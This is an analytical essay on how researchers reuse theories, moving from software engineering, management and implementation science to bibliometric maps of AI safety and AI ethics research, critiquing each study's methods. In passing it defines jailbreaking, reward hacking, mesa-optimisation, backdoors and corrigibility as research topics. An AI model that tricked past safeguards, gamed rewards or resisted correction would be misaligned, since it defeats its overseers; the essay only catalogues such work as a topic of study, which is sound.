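In *A Systematic Review of Theory Use in Software Engineering Experiments*, Hannay, Sjøberg and Dybå (2007) examined how researchers used theories. From 5,453 articles published in nine journals and three conferences between 1993 and 2002, they selected the 103 that reported controlled experiments on people doing software tasks. They counted a theory only if it helped explain the cause and effect under investigation, which excluded passing mentions and theories used only to define the method being tested.

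Only 24 of the 103 articles used a theory in this sense. They used 40 theories, 38 of which (95 per cent) each appeared in only one article. One exception, a probabilistic model of code inspection, appeared in three articles that shared some authors. The other was cognitive fit, the theory that people solve problems better when information comes in a form that suits the task, which appeared in two articles by different authors.

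The most common use, in 17 articles, was to justify a research question or hypothesis. In one experiment, for instance, researchers studied whether programmers work better when comments in the code name its design patterns, standard solutions to common design problems. According to the underlying theory, programmers understand code faster if they start with a general idea of its purpose and then fill in the details. The researchers assumed that comments about patterns would supply the general idea. They applied the theory but did not test it, because their prediction could have failed just because the assumption was wrong.

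Eight articles did test a theory. In one, groups negotiated software requirements by computer conference. Three theories about communication media implied that this would make the groups perform worse, but the results supported none of them.

The figure of 95 per cent comes from a small sample. The 40 theories had only 43 uses, spread over many topics, so no theory had much opportunity to appear twice. Comparing articles within a topic is fairer. Five articles on code inspection used six theories, and three on object-oriented design used five. Hannay and colleagues add that no other experiments on these two topics tested or developed the theories that authors had proposed. This is better evidence that researchers were not building on each other's theories, though theories proposed near the end of the period had little time to be taken up.

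Hannay and colleagues also provide partial data on whether theories were used by their originators or by outsiders. About a third of the theories originated in the reviewed articles. The rest came from earlier publications, and for 18 of the 40 theories the articles cited only work from outside software engineering, in fields such as cognitive psychology. A theory that a software researcher borrows from a psychologist has outside use even if no other software researcher uses it. So although 95 per cent of the theories appeared in only one article, as many as two-thirds may have had outside use. The true figure could be lower because some researchers may have drawn on their own earlier work.

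Researchers may also have used no theory because they could not find one that fitted. In nine of the 103 articles, the authors said they lacked a relevant theory or wished for one.

### Tests of management theories

Management researchers often publish a theory in one article and leave others to test it. *Bridging the Great Divide Between Theoretical and Empirical Management Research* (Edwards, Berry and Kay, 2014) compared the propositions in 20 highly cited theoretical articles with the hypotheses in 361 empirical articles that cited them. The vast majority of the propositions never became hypotheses, and less prominent theories have probably done no better.

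However, researchers can test a theory without testing most of its propositions. If they test the two most important of a theory's ten propositions, they have tested the theory, even though 80 per cent of its propositions remain untested. Cucina and McDaniel (2016), in *Pseudotheory proliferation is damaging the organizational sciences*, overlook this when they cite the study as showing that most theories in the *Academy of Management Review* were never tested.

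They also describe an earlier study of the same journal by Kacmar and Whitfield (2000). Most articles that cited a paper from the journal did not test its hypotheses, and nobody had tested any of the hypotheses in almost half of the original papers. As reported, neither this result nor the one from Edwards and colleagues distinguishes tests by a theory's originators from tests by others, so the share of theories that outsiders have tested could be even smaller.

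Cucina and McDaniel blame journals, which ask authors for new theoretical contributions and seldom publish replications. They would reserve the word "theory" for a hypothesis that many studies have tested and supported. That definition would make counting reuse pointless, because an idea used in only one study could not be a theory.

### Citation networks around implementation frameworks

Implementation researchers study how to get effective treatments and programmes into everyday use. They plan this work using frameworks, which set out the steps involved or the factors that help and hinder change. A 2012 review by Rachel Tabak and colleagues listed 61 of them. In *Assessing citation networks for dissemination and implementation research frameworks* (2017), Skolarus, Lehmann and colleagues measured theory reuse by counting the citations to each framework, then built a citation network from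 the papers that had followed ten prominent ones.

For 50 of the 61 frameworks, the main reference was a journal article. By January 2016, these articles had averaged between 0.7 and 103.3 citations per year since publication. Together they had 7,529 citations, and three articles accounted for half of them. The median article had about 50 citations and the least cited had five, so Skolarus and colleagues' conclusion that most of the frameworks were rarely cited is a little too strong. Tabak and colleagues had started their list with commonly cited frameworks, so they probably missed many that had gone unnoticed.

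To build the network, Skolarus and colleagues took eight highly cited frameworks from the list and added the Knowledge to Action framework and the Theoretical Domains Framework. A program searched Google Scholar for documents that cited the articles on these ten frameworks, then for documents that cited those, and so on, taking a sample at each step. The network had 355 documents from 1996 to 2014. Skolarus and colleagues report 302,472 citation links between these documents, but 355 documents can form only 62,835 pairs, so the larger number is probably the total of all citations to the documents.

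They then looked for the network's main path, the chain of articles that connects it. An article's traversal weight is the share of all citation paths that run through it. If B and C both cite A, and D cites only B and C, then two paths lead from A to D, one through B and one through C. A and D are on both paths, so each has a weight of 1, while B and C each have a weight of 0.5. Skolarus and colleagues kept only the links in the top 5 per cent by weight, which left 15 articles, including seven of the ten they had started from.

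| Starting article | Citations per year | Traversal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to Action (2006) | 160.6 | Not on main path |
| Greenhalgh's model of innovation in service organisations (2004) | 103.3 | 0.24 |
| Szulanski's "sticky knowledge" (1996) | 102.6 | Not on main path |
| Theoretical Domains Framework (2005) | 61.3 | Not on main path |
| RE-AIM (1999) | 45.7 | 0.09 |
| Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (2009) | 42.8 | 0.18 |
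| Aarons's model for public services (2011) | 29.5 | 0.12 |
| Proctor's model of implementation research (2009) | 24.5 | 0.03 |
| Klein and Sorra's implementation effectiveness model (1996) | 22.4 | 0.14 |
| Promoting Action on Research Implementation in Health Services (1998) | 22.3 | 0.34 |

The two measures rank the articles very differently. The article with the fewest citations per year has the highest traversal weight, and three of the four with the most citations per year are not on the main path. Age explains some of this, since many paths can start from an early article, but Szulanski's article is also early. It is about how companies transfer good practice between parts of the business, and it probably brought a separate literature into the network. Four of the five journals with the most documents in the network are management journals, which together have 79 documents, compared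 with 20 for *Implementation Science*.

Skolarus and colleagues say that health and management researchers often work quite separately, despite some crossover. They did not measure this separation, but they could have used the citation network to do so. This would have meant labelling each document as health or management, then comparing the share of citations within groups to the same share in rewired copies of the network. Without such a comparison, Szulanski's absence from the main path only hints at a divide.

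Sampling may also have affected which articles ended up on the main path. Skolarus and colleagues used the same program to build a second network around Tabak's review, and it included only 17 documents that cited the review directly, although Web of Science already listed 388. After two or three steps, the network was far from the topic. Its most cited documents include a textbook on research methods in sport and a summary of guidelines for low back pain. Every document was supposed to follow from the review, but 51 of the 239 have earlier publication dates. Wrong dates or different editions of books might explain this.

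The paper does not separate work by a framework's originators from work by others, but its reference list allows a rough split for the main path. Of the eight articles on the path that were not starting points, three share an author with one of the ten frameworks. One is Tabak's review, whose co-author David Chambers had also helped write Proctor's model. The other five share no author with any of the ten, so people other than the originators wrote a good part of the main path. But three of those five are reviews or syntheses, which can discuss a framework at length without applying it.

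An advantage of starting from a list of frameworks rather than a keyword search is that unused frameworks stay in the count. *Connecting the bibliographic-directed citation networks of translational research and implementation science* (2025) includes a map of translational science, a neighbouring field concerned with turning discoveries into treatments. A search found 6,111 publications, but the analysis covered only the 2,360 in the network's largest component. The most linked of these introduced a framework for research in genomics. A framework that nobody had taken up would probably have been among the 3,751 publications left out, so a network like this cannot show what share of frameworks go unused.

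### From citations to uses

Skolarus and colleagues accept that citing a framework does not mean using it, and they describe two reviews of how researchers had used a framework. In *Using the Knowledge to Action Framework in practice*, Field, Booth and colleagues (2014) used three databases to collect citations to the framework's original paper. Some citing authors had only mentioned the framework, while others had built it into the design, delivery and evaluation of their projects.

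In the other review, Kirk and colleagues (2016) searched for empirical studies that had used the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research and found 26. The framework's original article had 257 citations in January 2016, which suggests about one use for every ten citations. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two counts come from different searches and dates. If each citation of a framework had an independent one-in-ten chance of being a use, a framework with five citations would have a 59 per cent chance of having no uses. Even the 26 studies often did not explain why they had chosen particular concepts from the framework or how these related to the results.

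Theories of health behaviour can be much more widely shared. *Examining the application of behaviour change theories* (2020) covers 13 reviews of research on behaviour during disease outbreaks. The health belief model, in which people take precautions if they feel threatened and expect the precautions to work, appeared in nine of them. The theory of planned behaviour appeared in eight and protection motivation theory in seven. Four more theories appeared in three or four reviews, and the rest in two at most.

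One of those four, the theory of reasoned action, is an earlier version of the theory of planned behaviour. All three reviews that included the older theory also included the newer one, so merging the two theories would leave the total at eight. However, counting reviews does not show how often researchers used each theory. A review adds one to a theory's total whether one of its studies used the theory or fifty did, and several reviews may cover the same study.

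### Why the counts cannot be ranked

None of these counts fully separates use of a theory by its originators from use by others. Hannay and colleagues come closest, because they identify the theories that the reviewed authors had proposed themselves and say whether articles sharing a theory had different authors. The table includes McPhetres and colleagues' count of theories in *Psychological Science* for comparison.

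| Field | Source | Unit | Number of theories | Share used once | Outside use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Anderson, reported by Craig | Inclusion in one of 7 textbooks | 249 | 78% | Not measured |
| Software engineering | Hannay and colleagues | Explanatory use in one of 103 articles on experiments | 40 | 95% | Partly measured: reviewed authors proposed about a third of the theories |
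| Management | Edwards and colleagues | Proposition tested in one of 361 citing articles | 20 theoretical articles | Not reported | Not reported |
| Implementation research | Skolarus and colleagues | Citation | 61 frameworks | Not measured | Not measured |
| Psychology | McPhetres and colleagues | Name in one of 2,225 articles | 359 | Most | Not measured |

The textbooks in Anderson's sample had far more opportunity to overlap than the software articles did, because an average textbook covered about 50 theories, while the articles that used any theory averaged fewer than two. A textbook author can also cover a theory in a paragraph, whereas a software researcher had to use it to explain an experiment. The table therefore doesn't show that software engineers share theories less than communication scholars do.

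The number of textbooks or articles sampled also affects how many theories appear just once. A theory with a one in ten chance of appearing in any given textbook or article will often appear just once in a sample of seven, but will almost never appear just once in a sample of 103.

The studies also compiled their lists of theories differently. Hannay and colleagues, like McPhetres and colleagues, found theories by reading articles, so every theory on their lists appears in at least one article, which may be the one that introduced it. Skolarus and colleagues took theirs from an existing review, so their list could include a framework that nobody had used. Edwards and colleagues chose theories that were already highly cited. A theory that only its originator ever mentioned could therefore count as "used once" in the software engineering study, have no uses in the implementation research study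 and be missing from the management sample.

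## Maps of AI safety research by topic, text and citation

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is roughly the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and AI ethics is the study of whether people build and use such systems fairly and responsibly. Researchers have mapped these fields by counting papers, comparing their wording and grouping them by citation. The maps define AI safety differently, and a map's definition partly determines which gaps it can show.

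### Where the maps draw the boundary

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, define AI safety by the question of how to make AI safe for humans, and include AI ethics and AI policy as branches alongside a technical one. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), include only technical research on unintended AI behaviour, leaving out legal, political and social research. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines AI safety research as research on making AI systems work as intended in real-world use with few harmful side effects. Its definition includes work on reducing bias in AI systems but not arguments about what fairness means.

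*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) covers AI alignment, which it describes as research on developing machine intelligence in ways that lead to good outcomes and avoid bad ones. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers only work that makes large-scale misuse or accidents less likely. It includes 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

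*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) included papers whose stated motivation involved a clear need for safe AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treated safety and ethics as two fields and defined each by the source of its papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences, and the safety papers mostly from laboratories.

A paper on how to stop a hiring program from discriminating against women counts as AI safety research under both ETO's definition and that of Juric and colleagues. The 2026 comparison counts it as AI ethics if one of the two conferences published it. A map that includes fairness in AI safety can't show a divide between safety and ethics unless it labels the two separately.

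| Map | Corpus | How it forms groups | Groups | Links between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Search results from three databases, 1985–2019 | Search terms | 11 subfields | Not measured |
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 papers | Citations | 8 clusters in three areas | Not reported |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 2,845 forum posts and preprints | Similar text | 5 clusters | Not measured |
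| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers | Terms that appear together | 4 clusters of terms | Between terms only |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 1,770 ethics and 1,780 safety papers | Source of the paper | 2 fields | Text similarity and shared problems, no citations |

### Subfields from search terms and vocabulary

Juric and colleagues wrote a separate search for each subfield and adjusted it in the Scopus database until about 90 per cent of a sample of results was relevant. They then ran the same searches in Web of Science and Google Scholar. This method limits the number of irrelevant papers but doesn't show how many relevant ones the searches missed. They left out some areas, such as verification, because every search they tried returned too many irrelevant papers.

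They found that interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their outputs, contributed most to the field's growth up to 2019. Policy research barely existed before 2018. There were few papers on reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

None of the five journals with the most technical papers was among the five with the most ethics papers. *Expert Systems with Applications* led the technical list with 249 papers, while *AI and Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology* led the ethics list with 32 each. But people can read journals they don't publish in, so this is only weak evidence of a gap between technical and ethics research. Juric and colleagues point out that much AI safety work appears only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. They think this makes reinvention more likely, but they counted papers and did not look for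 cases of it.

For their 2025 review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 2,666 papers by searching two databases and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383. They then used VOSviewer, a program by van Eck and Waltman, to draw a network of the terms in the titles and abstracts. The program links two terms when they appear in the same title or abstract, and it groups terms that often appear together. It found four clusters:

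- human and social concerns, such as trust and accountability
- safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards
- supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples and may have to cope with errors in them
- adversarial attacks, where someone designs an input to make a system fail, and defences against them

These are clusters of words, not papers. An abstract that contains both "trust" and "adversarial" helps link the first cluster to the fourth, even if its author has read nothing from either group of researchers. The map therefore shows which ideas authors mention together, but not whether specialists in reinforcement learning cite specialists in adversarial attacks.

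Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the review to argue that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering and covers much more than existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The review shows that many peer-reviewed papers address practical problems in current systems. But it can't show how central existential risk is to the whole field, because it leaves out the online forums where some communities discuss AI safety most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this limit.

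### Alignment research in forum posts and preprints

Kirchner and colleagues did include forum posts. They gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website for alignment researchers, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They then grouped these texts by similarity:

1. They joined the title of each paper to its abstract. Forum posts often lack an abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.
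2. A language model called SPECTER turned each text into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. A program called k-means sorted the embeddings into five clusters. It picks five centre points, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.
4. Another program, UMAP, reduced each embedding to two numbers so that they could draw the texts on a flat map.

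The user has to tell k-means how many clusters to find. Kirchner and colleagues chose five after checking how well different numbers fitted the data, but they admit the choice is partly subjective. They named the clusters by looking at who wrote the most in each one, then checked the names against the most common words.

| Cluster | Subject | Texts | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | S. Armstrong (154) |
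| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | S. Armstrong (54) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | J. Steinhardt (20) |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | S. Levine (55) |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | D. Kokotajlo (21) |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the stated number of texts in the corpus, so they are best treated as approximate.

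The clusters share some authors. Stuart Armstrong, with 239 texts in all, is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, and Paul Christiano is among the top five in two. Kirchner and colleagues did not analyse this overlap, but it is the best evidence in their study of contact between the clusters. However, it comes from unusually productive authors, whereas most researchers in the corpus wrote fewer than five texts and so had little opportunity to appear in several clusters.

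The clusters on foundations, values and governance consist mostly of forum posts, while those on agents and tools consist mostly of arXiv preprints. A citation database that covers preprints but not forum posts would miss much of the theoretical work. It could also make researchers who write about language models look cut off from theory, even if they regularly link to forum posts.

Kirchner and colleagues used citations to help find missing papers, not to measure contact between clusters. The number of arXiv papers in their collection fell sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising, so they suspected that they had missed recent papers. To find these, they trained a program to separate alignment papers from other AI research. The positive examples were the 707 alignment papers, and the negative examples were 1,679 arXiv papers that the alignment papers cited but that were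 not in the alignment collection.

They trained the program on 80 per cent of these papers and tested it on the rest. It scored an AUC of 0.75, which means it ranks a random alignment paper above a random paper of the other kind three times out of four. They then ran it on papers from arXiv's AI section and added 4,621 of them to the dataset, more than six times the original number.

This figure is not a reliable estimate of the field's size. If 1,000 papers out of 50,000 are relevant, a program that wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others will add 2,450 irrelevant ones. When alignment researchers cite a work, the method also treats that work as an example of non-alignment research. This is reasonable for a filter but unhelpful for studying influence. Kirchner and colleagues had collected the cited papers, so they could have used bibliographic coupling to compare the references of different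 clusters, but they did not.

### Problems that safety and ethics share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study compares AI safety with AI ethics. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of two conferences, one on AI, ethics and society (833 papers) and one on fairness, accountability and transparency (937 papers). AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers are the 383 from the earlier review plus 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers.

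This makes it hard to tell a difference between fields from a difference between sources. The two conferences invite work on the social effects of AI, while many of the laboratories build AI systems and would be likely to publish technical papers whatever their views on ethics. The source of a paper is also an unreliable guide to its field. The paper that introduced corrigibility, the idea that an AI system should let people correct it or shut it down, appeared at a 2015 workshop called "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics", but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it as safety research. A fairer test would compare ethics and safety papers from the same conference or laboratory.

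To compare the problems the papers address, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety, along with ways to reduce them. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers and gave each paper up to three categories from its own field's list. In a second round, the same person could choose from either field's list. They counted an ethics paper with a safety category, or a safety paper with an ethics category, as a sign of overlap.

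Some problems belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers covered algorithms that manage workers, data collected without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Safety papers covered attackers who tamper with the reward signals a system learns from, systems that improve themselves, and language models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. The fields also used different methods. Ethics researchers often involved the people an AI system affects, which safety researchers almost never did.

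They shared other problems but usually approached them differently:

| Shared problem | Emphasis in ethics | Emphasis in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explanations that people can understand and act on | Understanding, monitoring and controlling what happens inside a model |
| Flawed benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Robustness, misuse and loss of control |
| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
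| Unclear origins of data | Transparency, copyright and abusive content | Capabilities, memorisation and generalisation |
| Changes in data after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |

An overlap can also be very small. Malicious use is one of the shared problems, but the ethics list's categories for it were applied only 33 times in total, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions.

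The coding behind these figures is less certain than it looks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh shuffled the papers and the categories to reduce the effect of their order, but they had only one coder, so they could not measure agreement between coders. McPhetres and colleagues' coders often disagreed even on yes-or-no questions, and choosing up to three risks from a list of 116 leaves more room for disagreement. Another coder might have found a different amount of overlap, especially for papers whose abstracts mention a problem only briefly.

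Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields work together on shared problems while being open about their disagreements. They warn that if the fields merely coexist, researchers in one may rediscover ideas from the other without citing them. They did not compare reference lists, so they cannot tell whether this has happened. But the overlap shows where to look, because researchers have most to lose from ignoring each other when they work on the same problem.

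### Why similar wording does not prove mutual reading

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two fields were becoming more alike in their wording. They computed an embedding of every title and abstract, then took the cosine similarity of each ethics paper with each safety paper from the same year. The yearly average rose. They then compared the papers in each field with the average embedding of the other field and found that safety papers were moving closer to ethics, not the reverse.

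They suggest that the fields may be converging in content, but caution that AI writing tools may be responsible for part of the recent rise. If researchers in both fields use similar chatbots to polish their abstracts, the abstracts will sound more alike even if the research does not change. Another possible cause is a shared change of subject, since two fields that both start studying language models will use the same technical terms even if they ignore each other's work.

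Two comparisons would help to separate these explanations. The first is between papers in the same field. If the average similarity between fields rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while the average within each field rises from 0.35 to 0.45, abstracts have become more alike everywhere, and the difference between the two averages is still 0.15. The second is with computer science papers unrelated to safety or ethics. If those have also become more similar to both fields, the cause is probably a general change in style or subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's graph includes neither comparison.

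Even a convergence that passed both tests would not show that researchers in the two fields read each other's work, because the embeddings in this study come only from titles and abstracts. Removing every citation between ethics and safety papers would not change the similarity scores. Two papers on jailbreaking, or tricking a language model into ignoring its safeguards, might have nearly identical abstracts because both tested the same popular chatbot, whether or not either author knew of the other's work.

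SPECTER, the model that Kirchner and colleagues used, comes somewhat closer to measuring citation, because its makers trained it to give similar embeddings to papers that cite each other. Two alignment texts close together on the map therefore resemble pairs of papers linked by citation elsewhere in science. But SPECTER uses only their wording, so their closeness doesn't show whether they cite each other. Kirchner and colleagues warn that texts in the same cluster may have different methods and research agendas, which fits Yoo's finding that papers with similar text often belong to different agendas.

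Two groups of researchers may engage with each other's work even if they use different wording. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study how people interact with AI, but safety researchers often describe this as a multi-agent system in which some agents are human. An ethics researcher could respond in detail to a paper that uses this description and still write an abstract that shares few words with it.

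Text similarity is more useful for deciding which reference lists to check. The 2026 corpora contain about 3.15 million pairs made up of an ethics paper and a safety paper. An analyst could take the thousand most similar pairs, leave out those published too close together for either author to have seen the other's work, and count how often the later paper cites the earlier one. Doing the same for pairs within each field would show how much citation to expect between papers this similar. The list of papers is public, so most of the extra work would be collecting the references.

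### Clusters built from citations

Toner and Acharya did use citations to group papers. They started from CSET's Map of Science, which divided the world's research papers into clusters according to their citations. They looked for three areas of safety research: robustness, which aims to make AI systems reliable in unusual or hostile conditions; interpretability; and reward learning, in which a system infers what people want instead of following a fixed goal. They selected clusters in four steps:

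1. They listed keywords for each area, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning".
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers used one of the keywords and at least half were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on a safety topic.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped those in which less than 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight.

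This method can find safety papers that don't use the expected keywords, because their citations place them in the same cluster as papers that do.

| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
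| Interpretability | Making models easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to train robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

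The report gives two different figures for each of the last two clusters. All the estimates have a margin of about ten percentage points.

These clusters group papers about related work, whose authors may not see themselves as safety researchers. The three most cited works in the reward learning clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, and the most cited is a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya think much of the work in these clusters has aims other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

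A ninth cluster, of 1,268 papers, contains philosophical and popular writing on the future of AI. About 41 per cent of the papers seemed relevant to safety. The cluster's most cited work is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The second most cited is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper in which AI researchers tried to turn general worries about AI into technical problems their colleagues could work on. This paper is therefore in a different cluster from the technical research it was meant to encourage.

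This doesn't necessarily mean that people who write about the long-term risks of AI are split from people who build safer systems, because the program has to put each paper in a single cluster, and "Concrete Problems" may also have received many citations from the other eight. Toner and Acharya report the size of each cluster and the growth and most cited papers of each area, but not how often the clusters cite one another.

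If someone did count those citations, the in-group share for the three areas would be a poor test of isolation, because the clusters were built from citations. A better test would compare how often interpretability papers cite robustness papers with how often they cite papers in non-safety AI clusters of similar size and age. If they cite robustness papers no more often, then calling both areas "AI safety" has not brought them closer together.

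Much of the necessary data already exists. For each cluster, the current Map of Science lists the clusters it cites most and those that cite it most, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the map. However, the clusters have changed since Toner and Acharya's report. Since December 2025, they have been based on both direct citations and text similarity, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying dataset. Two papers can now be in the same cluster because their abstracts are alike, even if no citation connects them.

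Two other features of the new method could hide a young or isolated group. The program dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 documents and moves each document to the remaining cluster it is most strongly connected to. A school with 40 papers would therefore be absorbed into other clusters, even if its papers rarely cited the work in them. The program also forms the clusters without papers less than 1,000 days old, which it adds afterwards. In the December 2025 version, papers published after about March 2023 did not affect the cluster boundaries, although alignment research has grown quickly since then.

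The map's "AI safety" filter returns any cluster in which at least 10 per cent of the recent articles are about AI safety, so most citations between two such clusters could have nothing to do with safety. A related study by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco, described in ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, applied a higher threshold and found 18 clusters in which at least 25 per cent of the articles used terms connected with trustworthy AI.

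The field's apparent size also depends on how it is defined. Toner and Acharya's eight clusters made up less than 1 per cent of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* puts the share at 2 per cent, or about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO used its broader definition and classified individual articles instead of whole clusters. The prominent clusters it lists include work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which would mostly count as ethics in the 2026 comparison.

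### Citation links and theory reuse within AI safety

None of these maps shows how often one subfield of alignment cites another, or how often researchers apply or test alignment theories that others proposed. They therefore don't show whether, for example, researchers working on the foundations of alignment and those working on language models build on each other's results.

A theory's appearance in several clusters does not show that outsiders have used it. "Risks from learned optimization", a 2019 paper by five people, introduced mesa-optimisation, the idea that training can produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. Two of the five, Scott Garrabrant and Evan Hubinger, are among the most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' corpus, but in different clusters. Garrabrant has 95 texts on alignment foundations, and Hubinger has 14 on tool alignment.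 Mesa-optimisation could therefore appear in both clusters without anyone beyond the original five having used it.

Corrigibility raises the same problem on a larger scale. Armstrong co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced it, so his 239 texts in the corpus cannot count as outside use. If an analyst searched for the word and found it in four of the five clusters, all the matches might be in Armstrong's texts.

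The maps contain a few hints about how far these theories have spread. In 2020, Juric and colleagues called mesa-optimisation important but added that nobody had yet shown its relevance to current practice. Six years later, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed it among the risks that safety researchers tend to address but ethics researchers do not. Both remarks concern the theory as a topic and do not separate papers that test it from papers that mention it, or work by its originators from work by others.

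Forum posts make such a count harder, because writers can use a word like "corrigible" without citing or linking to any source. A search for citations to the 2015 paper would miss these posts. But Kirchner and colleagues published their dataset of about 54 million words from papers, forum posts, blogs and other sources, so an analyst could search it for the names of theories. The analyst would still have to code the results by hand.

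## Who writes with whom in AI safety research

Two studies of AI safety measure co-authorship rather than wording or citations. Roytburg and Miller report that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly co-author with people in their own field. *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, reports that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to one connected co-authorship network. These findings are compatible, but some of Roytburg and Miller's claims conflict with their own null models.

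### From author lists to weighted links

A co-authorship network links every pair of people who have written a paper together. Newman built such networks in *Who is the best connected scientist?* from papers published from 1995 to 1999 in physics, biomedicine and computer science. He had trouble telling people apart. A biomedical database seemed to have 1,520,251 authors when he identified them by surname and all initials, but 1,090,584 when he used surname and first initial only. Such errors can hide a real link between groups if one person is counted as two, or create a false link if two people are counted as one.

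Long author lists cause another problem. A physics paper with 1,000 authors creates 499,500 links, many of them between people who have never met. Newman therefore assumes that authors divide their time equally among their co-authors. A paper with n authors adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between any two of them, so the weight of the link between persons i and j is

w_ij = Σ 1/(n_k − 1)

The sum runs over the papers they wrote together, and n_k is the number of authors on paper k. In Newman's example, two people have written three papers together, with four, two and three authors, so their link has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6. He defines the distance between two people as 1 divided by this weight, which is about 0.55 in the example. Under the weight formula, a person's link weights add up to the number of papers they have written with others, regardless of team size.

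The LessWrong study uses 1/√(n − 1), which it calls Newman's weighting. The square root makes the correction much weaker:

| Authors on the paper | Total link weight, uncorrected | With 1/√(n − 1) | With 1/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 497 | 50 |

Roytburg and Miller weight a link between two researchers by the number of papers they wrote together and don't correct for team size. A paper with 100 authors therefore adds nearly 5,000 times as much total link weight as a paper with two, compared with 50 times under Newman's formula.

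Both teams considered using citations and decided against it. Roytburg and Miller argue that co-authorship shows full engagement with another person's research, while citations are noisy and run in only one direction. Thieser, one of the two doctoral students who wrote the LessWrong post, says that citation counts are hard to adjust for age in a fast-moving field, and that a citation can be friendly or hostile.

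Joint authorship needs less interpretation than a citation, but it is weak evidence of who reads whom. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, not a lack of intellectual exchange.

### Safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025. They came from four conferences on machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics or trustworthy AI. They left out preprints, partly because many conference papers also appear as preprints and would count twice. They then filtered the papers in two steps:

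1. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831.
2. A language model read each title and abstract and judged whether the main topic was AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442.

The second step was necessary because the keywords matched so many unrelated papers. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords matched 41 per cent of unrelated papers and the ethics keywords 56 per cent. They also missed 9 per cent of the safety papers and 20 per cent of the ethics papers. The true miss rates are probably higher, because the test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

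Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the two checkers, but that is the raw agreement rate (111 of 120), uncorrected for chance. The model agreed with one checker on 109 papers and with the other on 113, so the filter still looks fairly reliable.

Roytburg and Miller reused the keywords to label the papers. A paper that matched only safety keywords was pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords was pure ethics, and the rest were mixed. They labelled each author the same way, after adding up the keyword scores of that author's papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper in the corpus, which removed 78 per cent of the authors.

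| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

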